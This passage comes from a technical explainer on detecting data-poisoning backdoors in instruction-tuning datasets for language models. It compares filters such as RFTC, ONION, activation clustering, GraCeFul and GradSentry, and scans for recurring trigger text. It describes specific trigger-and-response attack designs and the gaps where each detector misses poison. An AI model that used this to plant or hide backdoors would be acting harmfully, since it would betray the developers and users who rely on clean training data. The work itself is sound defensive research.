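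A capable model can make that comparison by judging whether the response answers the prompt. Necula and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in a similar way to grade their fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 10, with the lowest grades for answers that were unusable or didn't respond to the task. They also told Claude to treat the material as untrusted and to ignore any instructions inside it. A screener should copy that precaution, since an attacker wrote some of the text.

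In the invented dataset, a judge that read 20 random pairs from the "Sure" group would on average find about 17 in which "Sure" doesn't do what the prompt asks, but it would find almost no such pairs among the reviews. The refusals need a separate rule, because a refusal never does what the user asked but is the right response to a dangerous request.

### Giving extra weight to safety-critical prompts

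A screener can use a moderation model to give safety-related groups the extra attention that Tan and colleagues advise. *WildGuard* (2024), for example, presents an open tool that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, along with a training set of 86,759 items. The screener could run the tool on a sample from each group and raise the group's rank according to the share of harmful prompts. That share is 50 out of 60 for the "Sure" group and zero for the reviews.

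All the prompts in the refusal group are harmful, so harmful prompts should add weight to a group only if its shared response isn't a refusal. Adding weight is also safer than filtering out groups without harmful prompts, which would hide the harmless-prompt version of the backdoor from the reviewer.

### When the response varies

Exact grouping depends on the attacker repeating one response. If 50 poisoned examples were divided evenly between "Sure", "Of course" and "Certainly", each group would have 16 or 17. In the invented dataset, clean examples with the response "Sure" would bring that group above the floor of 20, but the other two groups might never be scored. Lowering the floor would bring in many small groups of names, numbers and dates. Tan and colleagues used a single response, so their results don't show whether an attack with several responses would need more poisoned examples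 to work.

A screener can group responses by meaning, partly with fixed rules. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) contains a rubric that classifies a response by its first clause alone, up to about 15 words, and puts both "Sure," and "Certainly!" in the class "comply". That class also includes "Here is" and responses that begin the requested story or essay directly. Most good responses in an instruction dataset would qualify, so a screener would have to limit the class to responses that consist only of agreement.

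Searching by embedding can find wordings that nobody thought to list. Von Recum and colleagues gathered their refusals by averaging the embeddings of a small set of known refusals and searching the dataset for the examples closest to that average. They had a language model check the best candidates, and added those that passed to the set before the next round. A screener could start from "Sure" and "Of course" instead, and repeat the search for other common kinds of short response.

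This takes more computation than a hash table, because the program has to embed every short response and run the language model's checks. It also lets more clean examples into the groups. Suppose the merged group in the invented dataset gained ten clean examples with "Of course" or "Certainly". It would then have 70 members, 50 of them poisoned, which a reviewer would notice immediately. But "Yes" can also mean agreement, and if the search pulled in 1,500 "Yes" answers from a single question-answering task, the poisoned share would fall to about 3%. The similarity threshold determines which happens, and nobody has published a good value for it. Running both versions is a sensible compromise, because exact matching keeps more clean examples out, while merging catches poisoned responses that vary in wording.

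### When the clean data grows

The "Sure" group in the invented dataset is easy to recognise because 83% of its examples are poisoned. If the ordinary data grows a hundredfold, to 990,000 pairs, and the attacker still contributes 50 poisoned examples, the ten ordinary "Sure" answers become 1,000. Only 4.8% of the group's 1,050 examples are then poisoned. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the backdoor would still work about as well.

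The diversity score does not reflect the change, because ordinary requests that "Sure" properly answers can be about anything, so the group looks diverse with or without the poison. The group may still reach the reviewer, who will probably misjudge it. In the small dataset, 20 random prompts from the group contain about 17 poisoned ones. In the large dataset, they contain one on average, with a 37% chance of none. The reviewer would have to read about 60 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and could easily mistake one strange pair among 60 for a careless annotator's error.

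The remedies help here if the screener applies them to every member of the group, not just a sample. Checking all 1,050 pairs takes little effort. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of the good answers would flag about 20 clean pairs and, if it worked well, most of the 50 poisoned ones. That leaves about 70 pairs at most, which a person can read. The same plan fails for a common answer like "Yes", because a 2% error rate would produce 2.4 million false alarms on a collection with as many one-token answers as FLAN.

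## Clustering longer responses, model representations and gradients

Grouping identical responses works when an attacker repeats a whole response, such as "Sure". If the attacker instead adds the same sentence to different correct answers, no two responses match, but clustering can still find these examples. Clustering sorts examples into groups by similarity, without predefined groups. It needs a list of numbers for each example, which can come from the words of the response, from a model's internal representation of the example, or from the change that the example would cause in the model during training.

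### RFTC: clustering the words of the response

Chen and colleagues' reference-model comparison is the first stage of their method, RFTC (Reference-Filtration and Tfidf-Clustering). The second stage clusters the responses that poorly match the reference answers.

In the first stage, RFTC splits each response into sentences and gives every sentence an overlap score:

P₂ = 100 × (two-word sequences that also occur in the reference answer) / (all two-word sequences in the sentence)

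The lowest-scoring sentence sets the score for the whole example, and RFTC treats any example below 10 as suspicious.

Suppose the reference model translates a sentence as "The storm damaged the crops", and the response in the dataset is "The storm did some damage to the crops. Get out of my way!" (Chen and colleagues used the second sentence as a malicious output.) The response's first sentence has seven two-word sequences. Two of them, "the storm" and "the crops", also occur in the reference model's translation, so the sentence scores 29. The second sentence scores 0, which makes the example suspicious. If the response were scored as a single piece, 2 of its 12 two-word sequences would match, and it would pass with a score of 17.

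The second stage turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the number for word w in response r is

weight(w, r) = tf(w, r) · log(N / df(w))

where tf is how often the word occurs in the response, N is the number of suspicious responses, and df is how many of them contain the word. Words that occur almost everywhere, such as "the", get a weight near zero. Two responses that share several uncommon words get similar vectors.

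RFTC then clusters the vectors with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. RFTC tries up to ten clusters and stops where adding another no longer improves the fit much. It treats the cluster whose members lie furthest from their centre on average as clean and deletes the others. The reasoning is that poisoned responses share a malicious sentence, while clean responses have little in common.

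### How well RFTC worked

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about short passages. The triggers were rare strings such as "QC", pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a particular sentence structure. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the data before and after filtering.

On IWSLT with rare-word triggers, RFTC detected 97.6% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 0.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 91.8% to 0. Across all three datasets and all three kinds of trigger, RFTC detected between 95.9% and 99.8% of poisoned examples, again with no measurable false positives.

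Both stages were necessary. The reference comparison alone flagged 14.3% of the clean IWSLT examples. Clustering alone ran out of memory on the full dataset, even on a machine with 256 GB. On a sample of 10,000 examples with the lowest poison rate, clustering ran but flagged 23.2% of the clean data.

The same sample also produced RFTC's worst result, which gets little attention in the paper. The full method caught only 65.4% of the rare-word poison. The attack used three trigger words, each with its own malicious sentence. Since 65.4% is close to two thirds, one of the three sentences probably ended up in the "clean" cluster with all its examples. At a poison rate of 1% per trigger, that would leave about 100 poisoned examples for one backdoor, which is enough to implant most of the simple backdoors researchers have tested.

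### ONION, which looks for odd words in the prompt

Chen and colleagues compared RFTC with methods including ONION, which ignores the response. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that ONION deletes each word of a text in turn and checks how much the perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to the language model GPT-2. A stray "QC" in the middle of a sentence raises perplexity sharply, so deleting it causes a large drop.

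ONION caught all the rare-word poison on IWSLT, but it also flagged 76.5% of the clean examples there, 85.4% on WMT18 and 58.7% on CoQA. Chen and colleagues had set the threshold at zero, so ONION flagged an example if deleting any one word made the text even slightly less surprising, and most ordinary sentences contain such a word. A higher threshold would flag fewer examples. *WeDef* (2022) chose its threshold with the help of held-out examples known to be poisoned or clean, which a screener doesn't have.

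A better threshold wouldn't help against fluent triggers. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION against an attack that rewrites the whole prompt in the style of the Bible, and 93–99% of triggered attacks still succeeded. ONION would also have trouble with a common trigger word such as "make".

### What RFTC takes for granted

RFTC needs a reference model that doesn't have the same backdoor. Chen and colleagues planted a different attacker's backdoor in each of seven reference models, and the results barely changed. They didn't test a reference model with the same backdoor. Given the trigger, such a model would produce the malicious sentence, so its output would overlap heavily with the poisoned response and the example would pass the filter. That could happen by accident if someone trained the reference model on the same public dataset. The reference model's size matters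 much less. A model with 2 million parameters wrongly flagged 29.7% of the clean examples in the first stage, but models with 9 million to 610 million parameters all flagged between 13% and 17%.

The reference comparison also suits translation better than most instruction data, because good translations of the same sentence share many phrases, while good essays on the same subject may share hardly any. Scoring a response by its worst sentence also makes long clean responses more likely to be flagged. If each clean sentence independently has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, a clean response with 20 sentences has an 88% chance of looking suspicious. The first stage would then pass most clean responses of this length to the second, when it was supposed to filter them out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers is an unsolved problem.

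The method also assumes that malicious outputs share wording. In these experiments they share identical sentences. A much simpler program could split every response into sentences and count how often each one occurs, using the same kind of hash table as exact response groups. "Get out of my way!" at the end of hundreds of unrelated translations would rank near the top. Chen and colleagues don't include this baseline, so it's unclear how much the clustering adds. Clustering should help most when the responses share vocabulary but no complete sentence, as fifty differently worded attacks on one politician might, but none of the tests covers that case.

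Shared wording may also be too small a part of a long response for clustering to detect. In Kong and colleagues' strongest attack, full and helpful answers all opened with the same agreeable sentence. The reference comparison might flag that sentence, but the TF-IDF vector describes the whole response, so several paragraphs of varied advice would outweigh the opening.

RFTC's riskiest assumption is that exactly one cluster is clean. Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on unpoisoned data, where it removed 4.74% of IWSLT, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.42% of CoQA. These losses did little harm to the fine-tuned models, but each dataset covers a single task. A general instruction set contains code, recipes, translations and arithmetic, and k-means could easily put several of these in separate clusters. RFTC would then keep only the loosest cluster and delete the clean examples in the others.

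### Legitimate one-word answers

RFTC should do especially badly on short labels. A one-word label has no two-word sequences to match, so RFTC would treat every "Yes" and "Positive" as suspicious, even when the reference model gives the same answer. In the second stage, all the "Yes" responses would have the same vector and form the tightest cluster possible, which RFTC would delete.

In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, that would mean deleting the 400 "Positive" reviews, the 400 "Negative" reviews and all 60 "Sure" examples, provided k-means gave each answer its own cluster. This would remove all the poison, but it would also remove 810 clean examples, or 8.1% of the clean data, and leave the model with no training in judging film reviews.

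Chen and colleagues don't measure this. CoQA does contain one-word answers, and RFTC flagged 0.0% of its clean examples in the poisoned tests, but the TF-IDF vectors for CoQA combined the question and the answer, so identical answers to different questions had different vectors. Adding the prompt to the vector may be a good remedy in general, but it would also separate the 50 "Sure" examples, which share only the word "xylophone" and their response. Using exact grouping for very short responses and RFTC only for longer ones avoids this problem.

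### Clustering what a model computes

Older methods examine a model's internals. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored classifier gives a poisoned input and an ordinary input the same label for different reasons, and that the activations should show the difference.

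Activation clustering first trains a classifier on the untrusted data and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example. It then groups the examples by label, compresses each example's activations to about ten numbers, and uses k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters.

In their one experiment on text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class. Activation clustering divided the class into groups of 4,798 and 479 and identified the poisoned reviews with 100% accuracy. The words that best described the smaller group included "travelerthehorse", "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

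K-means set to two clusters returns two even when the data is clean, so the method needs a further test for whether either is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues got the best results by retraining the classifier without the suspicious cluster and using it to label the excluded examples. It labeled 95% of the poisoned reviews positive, while a cluster from the unpoisoned version of the data kept its original label. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation, and it works because clean classes usually split fairly evenly (70/30 at worst), unlike poisoned ones.

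Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of activations but give each example a score. For each label, they subtract the average activation vector from every example's vector and find the direction v in which the results vary most. The outlier score of example i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is its activation vector and R̄ is the average. They remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. How many to remove depends on an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the screener has to supply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this often removed every poisoned image.

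Tran and colleagues also prove when the method is guaranteed to work. If a share ε of a label's examples is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the average activation vectors of the groups. At a poison rate of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 0.05%, they have to be about 110σ apart. The method may still work when the condition fails, but the formula shows why a fixed number of poisoned examples gets harder to find as clean data accumulates around it.

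### Why the good results did not carry over

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared their own word-statistics method with activation clustering and spectral signatures. They poisoned 20% of the training data for BERT, a small language model, on four classification tasks. With rare-word triggers, activation clustering missed 7.7% of the poisoned examples in SST-2, a set of film reviews, but 99.4% in AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. Spectral signatures missed more than half of the poisoned examples in every test.

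On AG News, activation clustering flagged 36.3% of the clean examples and less than 1% of the poisoned ones. It had evidently split the articles by some natural difference and flagged the wrong cluster.

Clustering missed 7.7% of the poisoned examples on SST-2, which left about 1,000 of the roughly 13,500 in the data. When He and colleagues had every method delete the same number of examples and retrained the classifier, the attack success rate after clustering was still 100%.

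Activation clustering missed more of the poison at lower poison rates. On QNLI, a set of question-and-sentence pairs, it missed 2.6% of the poison from a sentence-structure trigger at a poison rate of 20%, 24.7% at 10%, and practically all of it at 5% and 1%.

Another problem is that instruction data has no labels. Both methods look for a small, unusual group among examples that share a label, but most responses in a general instruction dataset are unique. The whole dataset could be treated as one group, but then the largest differences would be between tasks, such as code and poetry. The 2018 methods are still used where labels exist. For instance, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) refines spectral signatures for models that work with program code.

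Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, criticise forcing data into two clusters, because most datasets are clean and a forced split produces many false positives. Their method, Telltale, records how the loss on each example changes from epoch to epoch, converts this history into frequencies, and clusters the results with DBSCAN, which can return a single cluster plus outliers. It found at least 95.52% of the poison in all their tests and flagged no more than 0.61% of clean examples. But Telltale needs a loss history that covers many epochs. In their main tests, they trained image classifiers for 120 epochs and used the losses from only the last 25 to 35. Instruction tuning often lasts one to three epochs, which would leave almost nothing to record.

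### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

The gradient of an example describes how training on it would change each of the model's weights. A screener can calculate gradients before any fine-tuning and without labels. (Influence functions also use gradients, to estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular output.)

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, expected poisoned examples to have distinctive gradients because a backdoor is a simple rule that maps many different prompts to one kind of output, and models learn it faster than the real task. Their method, GraCeFul, calculates each example's gradient for the model's output layer, which converts the last internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression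 uses to separate broad patterns from fine detail, and keeps only the broadest 1/64. Finally, it compresses this to 32 numbers per example, splits the dataset into two clusters and deletes the smaller one.

They tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Every poisoned response was the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click on a malicious link. GraCeFul caught at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples in three datasets and 87–89% in the fourth, WebQA, and the attack success rate fell to 0 on all four. WebQA has 3,401 training examples, so about 40 poisoned ones stayed in the data without producing a working backdoor.

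Wu and colleagues also ran CUBE, which clusters a fine-tuned model's internal vectors, for comparison. It flagged every poisoned example, but between about half and six sevenths of the examples it flagged were clean.

GraCeFul did much worse when Chen and colleagues tested it on attacks with three triggers and three malicious sentences. It caught 34.0% of the poisoned examples from interjection pairs on an IWSLT sample and 66.7% on CoQA. These rates are close to one third and two thirds, as would be expected if a forced split into two clusters put one or two of the three malicious sentences in the smaller cluster. On CoQA, it also flagged 17–21% of the clean examples.

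It also uses a lot of memory. In Llama-2-7B, the output layer's gradient has 131 million entries per example. Keeping 1/64 of them leaves about two million, or 8 MB at 32-bit precision, so 10,000 examples need roughly 80 GB before the final compression.

### GradSentry: scoring each gradient separately

Zhao and colleagues published GradSentry in May 2026 as a replacement for clustering. It uses the same output-layer gradient but reduces it to a single score per example.

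A gradient for one layer is a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, and each pattern has a singular value σ that gives its strength. GradSentry cuts the matrix down to its first eighth of rows and columns, finds the 16 largest singular values, and converts them into shares:

pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

It then calculates the entropy of the shares and divides by the maximum:

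H = −(Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ) / log 16

H is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Two equally strong patterns give 0.25. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to have a high H because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor from them, which spreads the gradient over more patterns.

To set the threshold, GradSentry plots the distribution of scores and looks for the valley between a peak of clean examples at low scores and a peak of poisoned ones at high scores. If it finds no clear valley, it uses 0.7.

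Zhao and colleagues used the same malicious link and the same four question-answering datasets as Wu and colleagues, with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples per dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned. The four triggers were rare strings, a fixed sentence, several words spread over different parts of the prompt, and the Bible-style rewriting. GradSentry caught 100% of the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to 0 each time. The table also shows the share of examples that each method deleted from unpoisoned versions of the datasets.

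| Dataset | Poison caught by GraCeFul | Poison caught by GradSentry | Unpoisoned data deleted by GraCeFul | Unpoisoned data deleted by GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89–90% | 100% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 99–100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 100% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

The last two columns support the complaint about forced clusters, since GraCeFul threw away nearly half of a clean dataset. GradSentry does better, but almost half of the examples it flagged in the poisoned versions of WebQA were clean.

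GradSentry also caught every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%. In a dataset of 5,000, 1% is 50 examples, about the number that a simple backdoor needs. Fifty examples in a million would be too few to form a visible peak, so GradSentry would probably fall back on a threshold of 0.7. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 for some models to about 0.80 for others, so a fixed value could produce many false positives. Even at the 0.6% deletion rate GradSentry had on NQ, a million clean examples would produce about 6,000 false alarms.

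### What the gradient score may be measuring

For the output layer, Zhao and colleagues give the gradient as

G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ) hₜᵀ

with one term for each token t. Here pₜ is the model's predicted distribution over the vocabulary, yₜ marks the correct token, and hₜ is the model's internal vector at that point. Each term is a single simple pattern. Developers usually calculate the loss on the response only, and in that case a one-token response has a gradient with just one nonzero singular value and a score of 0.

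"Sure" would therefore get the lowest possible score and look cleaner than anything else in the dataset. If the end-of-response marker also counts, the score could reach at most 0.25. A response needs at least seven tokens to reach 0.7, whatever it contains. Under these conditions, GradSentry could not catch the poison in the "Sure" experiment. RFTC would do almost the reverse, deleting "Sure" together with every legitimate label.

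Response length may also partly explain GradSentry's good results. Longer responses contribute more terms to the formula and can score higher. The correct answers in these datasets are mostly a few words long, and the attack adds a clause and a link to each one. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, because every poisoned response is an ordinary answer with extra text. In a mixed instruction set, where clean responses range from one word to several pages, differences in length could hide the signal. A fair test would compare poisoned and clean responses of the same length.

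Other evidence also suggests that GradSentry reacts to the response rather than the trigger. It works best on the output layer and badly on layers near the input, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its robustness to the unusual output. Clean-label examples, such as the "tell me seriously" film reviews, have ordinary outputs, and these tests of the two gradient methods did not include any.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works and tries to make the gradients look normal. GradSentry still caught 100% of the poison. They claim this only for the attack they tried and say a more direct attempt might do better.

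### What each method needs

None of these methods strictly requires examples known to be clean, though having some would make it easier to choose thresholds for most of them. Their other requirements vary widely.

| Method | Model | Training on the suspect data first | Main memory use | What the screener must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFTC | Small model that can do the task | No | Word vectors of suspicious examples | The reference model lacks the same backdoor, and one cluster is clean |
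| ONION | GPT-2 | No | Very little | A suitable threshold |
| Activation clustering | Classifier | Yes | One vector per example | Labels |
| Spectral signatures | Classifier | Yes | One vector per example | Labels and a limit on the poison count |
| Telltale | Model for the task | Yes, for many epochs | One loss history per example | Suitable clustering settings |
| GraCeFul | Model to be fine-tuned, with access to its weights | No | About 8 MB per example for Llama-2-7B | Poison is present and forms the smaller cluster |
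| GradSentry | Model to be fine-tuned, with access to its weights | No | One number per example | A fallback threshold |

RFTC needs the least computation of the methods that Chen and colleagues measured, about a sixth as much per example as GraCeFul. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, the 9.01 million examples that Chang and colleagues used would take between 50 and 125 hours on one processor, and longer if the responses were much longer than those in the question-answering sets. A company that trains its own models can afford that. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service can't run GradSentry on that model, because GradSentry needs the weights. They could run it on an open model instead. This might work reasonably well for longer responses, because the clean and poisoned scores separated in all seven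 models that Zhao and colleagues examined.

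## Scanning for text that recurs at the start or end of prompts

The other check that Tan and colleagues recommend is to scan the prompts for text that recurs at the start or end. In their experiment the trigger was always the last word, so a program that counts last words would find it regardless of the responses. This helps with long responses, which the clustering methods had trouble with. For example, the scan would catch Kong and colleagues' strongest attack because its poisoned prompts share an ending.

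### The steps

The screener first separates the user's text from the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends, because otherwise every prompt would start and end the same way. The screener should still read the template, since *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that hides a backdoor instruction there and needs no poisoned training data. If the dataset stores an instruction and the text it applies to in separate fields, the screener should scan the start and end of each field, since the end of the instruction may fall in the middle of the full prompt.

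The program then splits the text into tokens. Whole words work well as tokens, in lower case and without surrounding punctuation. The program should keep symbols that stand alone and count each Chinese character as a separate token, so that it doesn't miss a 囧 attached to the last word.

A prefix tree counts how many prompts share each beginning. Each node holds one token, and prompts that start with the same tokens share a branch. The count at a node is the number of prompts that start with the tokens on the path from the root to that node. A second tree, built from the same prompts with their tokens reversed, counts the endings.

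```
for each prompt in dataset:
    tokens = split(lowercase(user_text(prompt)))
    add_path(start_tree, first 10 tokens)
    add_path(end_tree, last 10 tokens in reverse order)

add_path(tree, tokens):
    node = root of tree
    for each token in tokens:
        node = child of node for this token (create it if missing)
        node.count = node.count + 1

for each node with count >= 20:
    if some child has at least 90% of node.count:
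        skip the node, because the longer string covers it
    else:
        expected = (reference_count(node) + 1)
                   * size(dataset) / size(reference)
        score[node] = node.count / expected

show the reviewer the highest scores first
```

The 90% rule merges nested strings so that the reviewer sees a repeated sentence once instead of ten times. The reference is a set of prompts that the screener has some reason to trust. The screener uses it to determine how many times a string would normally start or end a prompt.

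Each prompt takes at most 20 steps, so the 9.01 million examples that Chang and colleagues used would need about 180 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Memory could be a problem, because most nodes belong to strings that occur only once. To save memory, the program can build the tree one level at a time and extend only the nodes that have reached a count of 20, since a string can't occur more often than a shorter part of it. Each prompt passes through one node per level, so at most 450,500 nodes on any level can reach that count.

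### A small tree

Suppose that 120 of the ordinary prompts in the invented dataset end in "it". The main branches of the tree for endings, read backwards from the last word, are then:

```
(end of prompt)        10,000
├─ negative               800
│  └─ or                  800
│     └─ positive         800
│        └─ review        800
│           └─ this       800
│              └─ is      800
├─ it                     120
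└─ xylophone               50
```

The six nodes in the top branch merge into "is this review positive or negative". The branch then divides because the reviews end in different words. The poisoned requests also differ, so no longer phrase containing "xylophone" recurs often enough to keep.

The reviews' closing question has the highest raw count and "xylophone" has the lowest. Suppose the reference has 100,000 prompts, of which 1,199 end in "it" and none end in either of the other strings.

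| Text at the end | Count | Expected count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is this review positive or negative" | 800 | 0.1 | 8,000 |
| "xylophone" | 50 | 0.1 | 500 |
| "it" | 120 | 120 | 1 |

Comparing prompts with the reference rules out "it" and would rule out other ordinary endings. The comparison also helps detect "make", Tan and colleagues' other English trigger. "Make" is common in prompts but rarely comes last, so 50 extra prompts ending in "make" would stand out. The closing question still ranks above the trigger because the reference happens not to contain that task.

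### Whether the position of a trigger matters

Scanning only the ends makes most sense if attackers have a reason to put triggers there. Raghuram and colleagues looked for such a reason by varying the position of the trigger "tell me seriously" in 181 positive reviews from SST-2. They put it at the end, at the start, at a random place, or just after the tenth word, and used the same position in training and testing. They also tested each model on three other collections.

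| Position of the trigger | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.23% | 72.94% | 84.97% | 77.47% |
| Start | 93.21% | 67.08% | 59.92% | 83.35% |
| After the tenth word | 84.87% | 40.59% | 38.42% | 33.64% |
| Random | 63.82% | 16.78% | 13.06% | 16.17% |

A model fine-tuned without the planted phrase made the same mistake on 3–10% of the reviews, so the random-position backdoor barely carried over to the other collections. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a phrase dropped into the middle of a sentence makes no sense there. When they moved the phrase to the next sentence boundary, success at random positions rose to 97.37% on SST-2. But SST-2 reviews are mostly a single sentence, so the next boundary is usually the end of the review, and the result is probably not a strong argument against scanning only the ends. On the other collections, the same model reached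 only 23–31%.

In this experiment, "end" means the end of the review, not of the prompt. The question "Is this review positive or negative?" followed every review, so the trigger was the seventh to ninth words from the end of the prompt. A scan of the last ten words includes it, but a scan of the last five would miss it.

A trigger phrase can also work in a different position from the one it had in the training data. The model trained with the phrase after the tenth word classified 96.60% of negative SST-2 reviews as positive when the phrase came at the end. A scan of the first ten words would narrowly miss the phrase in those training examples.

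The evidence above is older and comes from a model with 80 million parameters, on one kind of task. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three published backdoors in each of two larger models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then tried 50 harmful requests with the trigger at the start, in the middle and at the end. Averaged over the six combinations of model and backdoor, the attacks succeeded on 58% of requests with the trigger at the start, 51% in the middle and 42% at the end.

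Li and colleagues' conclusion that trigger position hardly matters is too strong. One of the attacks on Llama fell from 66% with the trigger at the start to 18% with it at the end, a drop too large to explain by the sample size of 50. The results don't show that the end works best in larger models. They also don't show where an attacker would best place a trigger in the training data, because Li and colleagues varied its position only at test time.

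*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) follows a common benchmark and inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random position in each instruction, so that the model can't learn to rely on where the word appears. Scanning the ends of prompts would miss most of these examples, but the trigger can still be found another way. The same harmful instructions also appear in the data without the word, paired with refusals, so a program that compares near-identical prompts with different responses would find that "BadMagic" is the only difference.

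The reasons for scanning the ends of prompts are therefore mostly practical. The scan takes almost no compute, and adding a word at the end is the easiest way to alter a prompt without spoiling its grammar. Tan and colleagues added a word there, as did Souly and colleagues in their Llama experiment.

### Telling triggers from templates

The reviews' closing question is a task template, text that a dataset's builders add to every example of a task. Templates are common in real collections and are the main source of false positives in this scan. If every task in Super-NaturalInstructions has its own opening instruction, a trigger with 50 copies could rank below more than a thousand legitimate strings.

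The simplest remedy is a whitelist of known templates, many of which are public, including those in the crowdsourced collection PromptSource. The program should cut a known template out of the prompt and scan what remains, rather than skip the whole prompt. Otherwise, whitelisting the closing question in Raghuram and colleagues' data would also hide the "tell me seriously" in front of it. A whitelist could also hide a trigger that is itself a known template. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found with Qwen3-8B that ordinary dataset instructions can serve as triggers.

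For strings that aren't on the list, the screener can check whether they appear across unrelated tasks, since a template normally belongs to one task. The entropy of the prompts' subjects can measure this. It is 3.3 bits for the prompts ending in "xylophone" and 0 for those with the closing question. As with response groups, the result depends on how the subjects are labelled.

Knowing who supplied each example helps too. "Please" ends prompts on every subject, but it comes from many people. A phrase that appears across ten subjects and comes from a single contributor is more suspicious, although some people end every request with "thanks in advance". Developers can also cause false alarms by attaching the same request, such as "Answer in one sentence", to examples from many tasks. These strings meet every criterion for suspicious spread, so a reviewer has to read them to recognise that they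 are harmless.

When clean-label poison is confined to one task, as in the film reviews, searching for strings that recur across tasks doesn't help. A better clue is the share of the task's examples that contain a string. The closing question followed all 6,920 reviews in the SST-2 training set, but the attackers added "tell me seriously" to only 181 of them, or 2.6%. A string that recurs in a small share of one task's examples is worth inspecting, unless the dataset's builders wrote several templates for the task and used each for some of the examples.

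### When the trigger is a whole instruction

An attacker can make the trigger look like one of those alternatives. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) changed the instruction in about 1% of the training examples and left the text and the correct response alone. In SST-2, this affected 69 positive reviews. The ordinary prompts gave a review and asked "Is the above movie review positive?" The poisoned ones began "Please read these reviews and write down your honest opinion about each one."

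When the new instruction came before negative reviews, the fine-tuned FLAN-T5 model classified 99.31% of them as positive. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on classifying hate speech, emotions in tweets and question types, using a different instruction for each, and the attack's success rate averaged 95% over the four datasets. Inserting rare words into the text itself had an average success rate of only 17%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed with either method.

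Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models are influenced more by the instruction than by the text it applies to. If so, that is another reason to scan the start and end of prompts, where instructions usually are. Even an irrelevant opening about the writer's chances of getting a PhD worked as a trigger 80% of the time on average.

The scan would easily find the poisoned SST-2 instruction, since its first ten words recur 69 times, but deciding that it is a trigger is harder. The instruction is fluent and suits film reviews, and all its prompts come from one task. A genuine paraphrase in a large set of templates could also have a share as small as 1%, and a new instruction from an honest contributor would also be missing from the whitelist.

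The prompts alone probably can't show whether the recurring text is a trigger or a harmless paraphrase, but the responses can. All 69 reviews have the response "yes", meaning positive, while a harmless paraphrase would appear with both answers. The word-frequency defence that Raghuram and colleagues propose relies on the same kind of imbalance.

Xu and colleagues also used the SST-2 instruction unchanged in the other three datasets, where it worked better than any trigger they had put in the text. This version is easier to catch because a string reused across tasks makes sense in only one of them. Here, a request for opinions on film reviews comes before a question about when Mount St. Helens last erupted.

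A further test replaced the instruction with encoded versions, some of which look like random characters. Models trained on these still responded at a high rate when given only the first 10% of the trigger. Because a fragment can be enough to activate the backdoor, deleting the flagged examples is safer than trimming the string from them.

### Looking for repeated text anywhere

A screener can also count repeated text anywhere in the prompt, not only at the start or end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* with a method called Bad Memorization Cleanser (BMC). They treat a backdoor as a form of memorisation in which a model memorises an element shared by many examples rather than a complete example.

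They support the idea with a bound on the error:

R < R̂ + √[(log d + log(1/δ)) / (2Nₑ)]

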